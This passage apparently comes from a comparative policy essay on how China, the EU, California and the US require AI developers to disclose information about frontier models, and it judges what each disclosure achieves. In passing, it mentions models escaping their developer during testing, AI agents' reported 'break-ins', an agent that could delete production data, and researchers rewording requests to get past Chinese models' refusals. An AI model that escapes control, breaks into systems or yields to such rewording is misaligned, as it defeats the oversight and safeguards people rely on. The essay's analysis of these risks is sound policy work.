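| California: transparency report | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| California: internal-use summary | Stays | Stays | Stays |
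| California: training-data documentation | Goes | Stays | Probably goes |

Keeping the model inside the company removes the most required disclosures. Of the three certain to remain, only the internal-use summary gives a government information about this particular model. The company would also have to report a critical safety incident, but only after something had gone wrong.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report only when a company "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. Access given mainly for development or evaluation is exempt. This exception lets outsiders look for faults before the company publishes a report, but it also lets an outside firm help develop a model for months before the public learns about it. The framework must at least explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively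 internally".

Publishing the weights ends the US federal review, which reportedly covers only closed models. The EU's exemption for open-source developers doesn't apply to this company, because its model carries systemic risk. The Commission could still order a recall, but it couldn't retrieve the copies that people had downloaded. Any university could now test the model without asking permission, but people who wanted to remove its safeguards would have the same access.

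A company that sells only to businesses gains most in China. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that the stricter treatment of public products might push some companies towards business customers, or lead them to launch abroad while they waited for a filing. But industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include some business products. A customer who builds a public app on the model can also use the lighter registration only if the model has a filing, so customers may still need the company to file with the CAC.

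The model is equally capable in all three cases, but most of these duties depend on who can use it. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk of misuse by strangers, but it works poorly for the risk that a model will escape its developer, since that can happen before anyone outside has used it.

### What each disclosure is mainly for

The table applies the five questions to the eight main disclosures. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far, which is very limited for several of the disclosures.

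| Disclosure | Severe harm? | In time? | Can anyone check it? | Can the recipient act? | Can outsiders see the result? | Main use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword lists and refusal tests | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only approvals | State control |
| Public registry entry | No | No | Barely | Barely | Partly | Market legitimacy |
| Training-content summary | No | Partly | Only its form | Yes | Partly | Copyright and privacy |
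| Model Report | Yes | Barely | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Safety oversight, after launch |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Safety oversight and market legitimacy |
| Internal-use summary | Yes | Often | Not by rule | Barely | No | Unknown |
| Government access | Mainly hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Safety oversight and state control |
| Audit report to the board | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Market legitimacy |

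**Keyword lists and refusal tests** do well on every criterion except their subject matter. The best evidence that they serve state control is that the CAC listed better blocking of politically sensitive content among the successes of its 2025 enforcement campaign. The experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues also supports this, since Chinese models refused political requests about China far more often than the same requests about other places. The contents of the keyword list are weaker evidence. The 2024 standard's minimums for "core socialist values" and discrimination add up to 2,500 entries (8 x 200 plus 9 x 100), so a company could choose the subjects of the other 7,500. Some of the required entries also cover pornography, terrorism and racial abuse, which most governments would want a chatbot to avoid.

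An entry in China's public registry mainly shows that a company has completed its paperwork. Lawyers present it to clients as a way to earn users' trust. The confidential part of the file is more useful to the state. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC has separate self-assessment templates for seven kinds of algorithm. The templates for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Companies must also report their monthly user numbers and how they protect children. An official could use those answers to find the largest channels of influence or the apps most likely to harm teenagers.

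**The training-content summary** doesn't fit well under safety, state control or market legitimacy. Even a perfect summary would reveal almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous. It mostly serves authors, photographers and people whose personal data ended up in a model. For personal data, Shen and colleagues call disclosure a necessary first step that achieves nothing until someone enforces privacy law. Evidence on how well the summaries work is discouraging, since in August no developer had listed the websites it crawled.

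**The Model Report** contains more about severe risk than any other document discussed here, and the AI Office has the power to act on it. The only public sign that the office has used it is indirect. In October 2026, the office reportedly demanded more information than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their agents' break-ins, but the documents it found insufficient may not have been Model Reports. Evidence that a Model Report had led the office to delay a launch would justify a much more favourable judgement.

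**Published frameworks** provide the clearest public evidence of outsiders using a disclosure to check a developer. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rule over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the rule was public. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, readers could see that it had dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks. But neither set of critics could make the company change course. The table also lists market legitimacy because companies get credit for publishing a framework regardless of its content.

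**The internal-use summary** can reach officials before a model is released. The emergency office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", which protects the company's secrets but also means that few people will notice if a summary lacks detail. The judgement here is "unknown" because outsiders have no evidence of whether the summary has ever been useful.

**Government access** is the only American arrangement under which officials can find something the developer missed. In June 2026 they used their influence for two well-documented purposes. One was safety, since Anthropic's models came back with a better safeguard. The other was to decide who could have a powerful product, since the controls shut out foreigners.

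**The audit report to the board** doesn't exist yet. The signatories have until December 31 to hire their auditors, but they have already received publicity for signing, so the commitment seems to have served market legitimacy so far. If a board delayed a launch because of an audit, that would be evidence that the report serves safety, though outsiders might not hear about it.

### Could China's filing catch a dangerous model?

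The judgement on China is based on what officials look for now. China's procedure is better suited to stopping a dangerous launch than the EU's or California's, because officials question the model before its release and the company has to wait for them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a fairly small change, which is to require developers to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing tests for severe risks on each new frontier model and report the results. Regulators could set the danger thresholds themselves or, as in California, leave that to developers. Regulators have added duties to the system before. In 2025, for example, the CAC added the labelling of AI-generated content to its registration procedures, as Pi and colleagues note.

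Chinese regulators have also acted on AI risks that had nothing to do with politics. Early in 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies, citing data security. The national cyber emergency centre warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The episode shows that regulators worry about agents going wrong, but they were reacting to a product already in wide use, and nothing in the episode suggests that a filing would have warned them.

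Chinese rules as a whole are weak on agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China covers the output of AI systems more completely than any other regime, partly through its labelling rules, but doesn't cover agents at all. The claim about agents may be slightly too strong, because *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, cites a policy document on agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026.

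The harder problem is whether officials can fully verify the detailed submissions they already receive, which Pi and colleagues doubt. Officials can use a list to judge whether an answer about the Party is acceptable, but they need a virologist to judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous. Companies start a filing when they want to release a model to the public, so it would not cover a model that escaped during testing.

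Another objection is that the first of the five questions is unfair to China, because it asks about severe harm and many Chinese rules deal with everyday harm. This objection has some merit. The World Internet Conference finds that fraud, cyberattacks and false content already do substantial damage, while the evidence on catastrophic risk still comes mainly from tests and expert opinion. Disclosures classed as "state control" can still be useful, since a label on a fake video may protect a pensioner from a scam now.

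The same report nevertheless recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors included people from Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax, although it doesn't represent their employers' views. People in Chinese industry evidently take the idea seriously, but the filing doesn't require such testing.

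### Secret access and political favour

Government testers with access to a model may find dangers that no public transparency report could describe, such as an unpatched flaw in hospital software. Such access also doesn't require a licensing system. The European Commission confirmed on June 1, 2026, that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic to get access to Mythos, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

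The American version gives officials unusual freedom. In commentary on the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the head of an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, decides which models qualify. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers, and that secret thresholds would let them widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI had limited a launch at the government's request and Anthropic had promised earlier access to its future models.

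Nobody has shown that officials used the review to favour a friend or punish a critic. But the current arrangement would make such abuse very hard to detect, which is a defect even if every official behaves well. On September 9, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the review framework and to have the government develop it transparently (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

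The White House is more secretive about its model reviews than the CAC is about its filings. The CAC publishes the name of every service that completes a filing, so outsiders can at least count approvals and see who has one. The White House doesn't publish which models it has reviewed. A few months after each launch, it could release the dates of access, the offices involved and whether officials asked for changes. These details wouldn't help a hacker, and they would give a company grounds to complain if it waited three months while its competitor waited three days.

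### Documents that developers write about themselves

An obvious weakness of published frameworks and reports is that the company under scrutiny writes them. Such disclosures can fail even without a commercial motive. UK government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use, but nobody verifies the records and there is no penalty for a bad one. Pi and colleagues examined the record for a tool meant to help police judge the risk of further domestic abuse. The detailed entry listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool came into use. Three years later, the police still hadn't added the assessment or updated their plans, and readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold.

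That record was still useful. A civil society group drew on the register when it investigated how British police use algorithms, and it would have had less information if the entries had been secret. Critics can start with a document that a developer writes about itself, but they then need a second source, such as an employee, an independent test or an auditor's findings.

The American state laws are slowly supplying those sources. California protects some employees who report a broken rule, and from 2028 Illinois will require a yearly audit with a public summary. A critic who suspected a false statement in a framework could then compare it with the auditor's findings. The White House Accord creates a similar auditor but withholds the findings from the people best placed to make that comparison.

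Making frameworks legally binding did at least address the problem of companies that published none. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, hadn't published the framework they promised. If one of the eight now trains a model above California's thresholds, it must publish a framework.

### A badge in any system

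China, the European Union and the United States all give companies something to advertise: a Chinese filing number, a signature on the EU Code or a place at the White House signing table. A disclosure can still be useful when a company uses it in a sales pitch, as with the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles advertise.

A badge is informative to customers only if a bad company would struggle to get or keep it. By that standard, the filing number for a chatbot is the most informative of the three, since officials test the model and may send it back several times. But the number mostly certifies that the chatbot gives acceptable answers. Liu and colleagues often got around Chinese models' refusals by rewording the requests, so a hospital shouldn't take the number as proof that a model resists misuse.

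Signing the Code commits a company to sending reports and admitting outside evaluators, and the AI Office can question the company if the reports are poor. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that this commitment is something of a burden. Signing the Accord is the least burdensome. It carries no penalties, and its first deadline came three months after the signing ceremony.

### Where comparative studies disagree

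The EU lets a company launch the most capable models on the day it submits its report, while China makes companies wait to launch a harmless chatbot. Older comparisons tend to characterize each government by its values, which is fair as a general description but misleading about disclosure. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the EU as combining strict rules with ethical concerns, and China as aligning AI with "core socialist values" while also addressing transparency and workers' rights. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) connects EU enforcement with the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act before harm is certain.

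Scholars disagree more sharply about whether the regimes are converging. Zhang and colleagues see a global convergence on frontier safety policies, in which developers decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Freshfields similarly tells clients that if they already comply with the EU's rules, they are well placed for California's, though it says the EU's approach centres on submissions to regulators and California's on publication. Gomez and co-authors compared how the two handle incidents and found that they differ over the basic categories of harm; "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53, for example, has no direct counterpart in the EU.

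The Gomez study appears in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a review that offers a way to reconcile the two positions. The review covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, and shows that governments address the same subjects with very different legal force. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the official testing bodies had the power to act on their findings.

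The World Internet Conference reached a similar result with a different sample and method. It scored 24 countries on 22 indicators and found them strongest on institutions and weaker on technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The weakness is probably real, because a Western research group and a report written largely in Beijing both identified it.

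Another dispute is whether disclosure rules change the model or only the paperwork. Christoph, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that AI rules spread abroad less readily than the EU's privacy law did. Companies had to rebuild their data systems for that law and then used them everywhere, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model worldwide and write the long documents only for Europe. Iradukunda, writing a year earlier, argued instead that the Code becomes a global baseline for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* discusses a related "New California Effect" in the United States, in which one state's rules influence a much larger market, but leaves open whether federal law will end it.

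Christoph seems right about most disclosures and Iradukunda about most safeguards. A company can easily write a training-content summary for Europe alone, but a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents will probably run everywhere, because no company wants to sell a version without it. The best example of a national rule reaching foreign users may be Chinese. Researchers found political censorship in DeepSeek's downloadable R1 model. If DeepSeek put it there to satisfy the CAC, a filing in China has shaped what people in other countries can learn from the model, even when they run it on their own computers.

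Studies disagree about whether China requires companies to report AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California required such reports. Zhang and colleagues write that Chinese regulations also require incident reporting. The two studies probably define incident reporting differently, because China's duty comes from general cybersecurity rules. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 for mostly waiting until someone has suffered harm, with California's clause on deception as the exception. It proposes that developers report earlier when little time remains to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*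 (2026) notes that none of the EU, California and New York laws defines the word "incident" by itself.

Descriptions of China's AI rules differ partly because of who wrote them. Zou and co-authors see content safety as the concern the rules share, and the Asia Society thinks the government's first priority is controlling information. Zhu and co-authors, writing in *Science*, describe the same framework as friendly to innovation and openness. Some of Zhu's co-authors work at DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are subject to the regulator. That may bias them, but they may also know better than outsiders how the regulator behaves. All three descriptions appear in the review by Zhang and colleagues, and all could be accurate, since a government can leave engineers alone and still monitor the political content their products produce.

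Pi and colleagues decline to judge whether registers work. They argue that researchers first need to establish what a register does, and they concede that they couldn't observe how Chinese officials check a submission. The other comparisons have the same limit, because Schwab and colleagues counted provisions in legal and policy texts and the World Internet Conference scored public information. Finding out how often a disclosure has changed a model would require interviews with the officials who read the filings and Model Reports, or with the engineers who had to respond to them.
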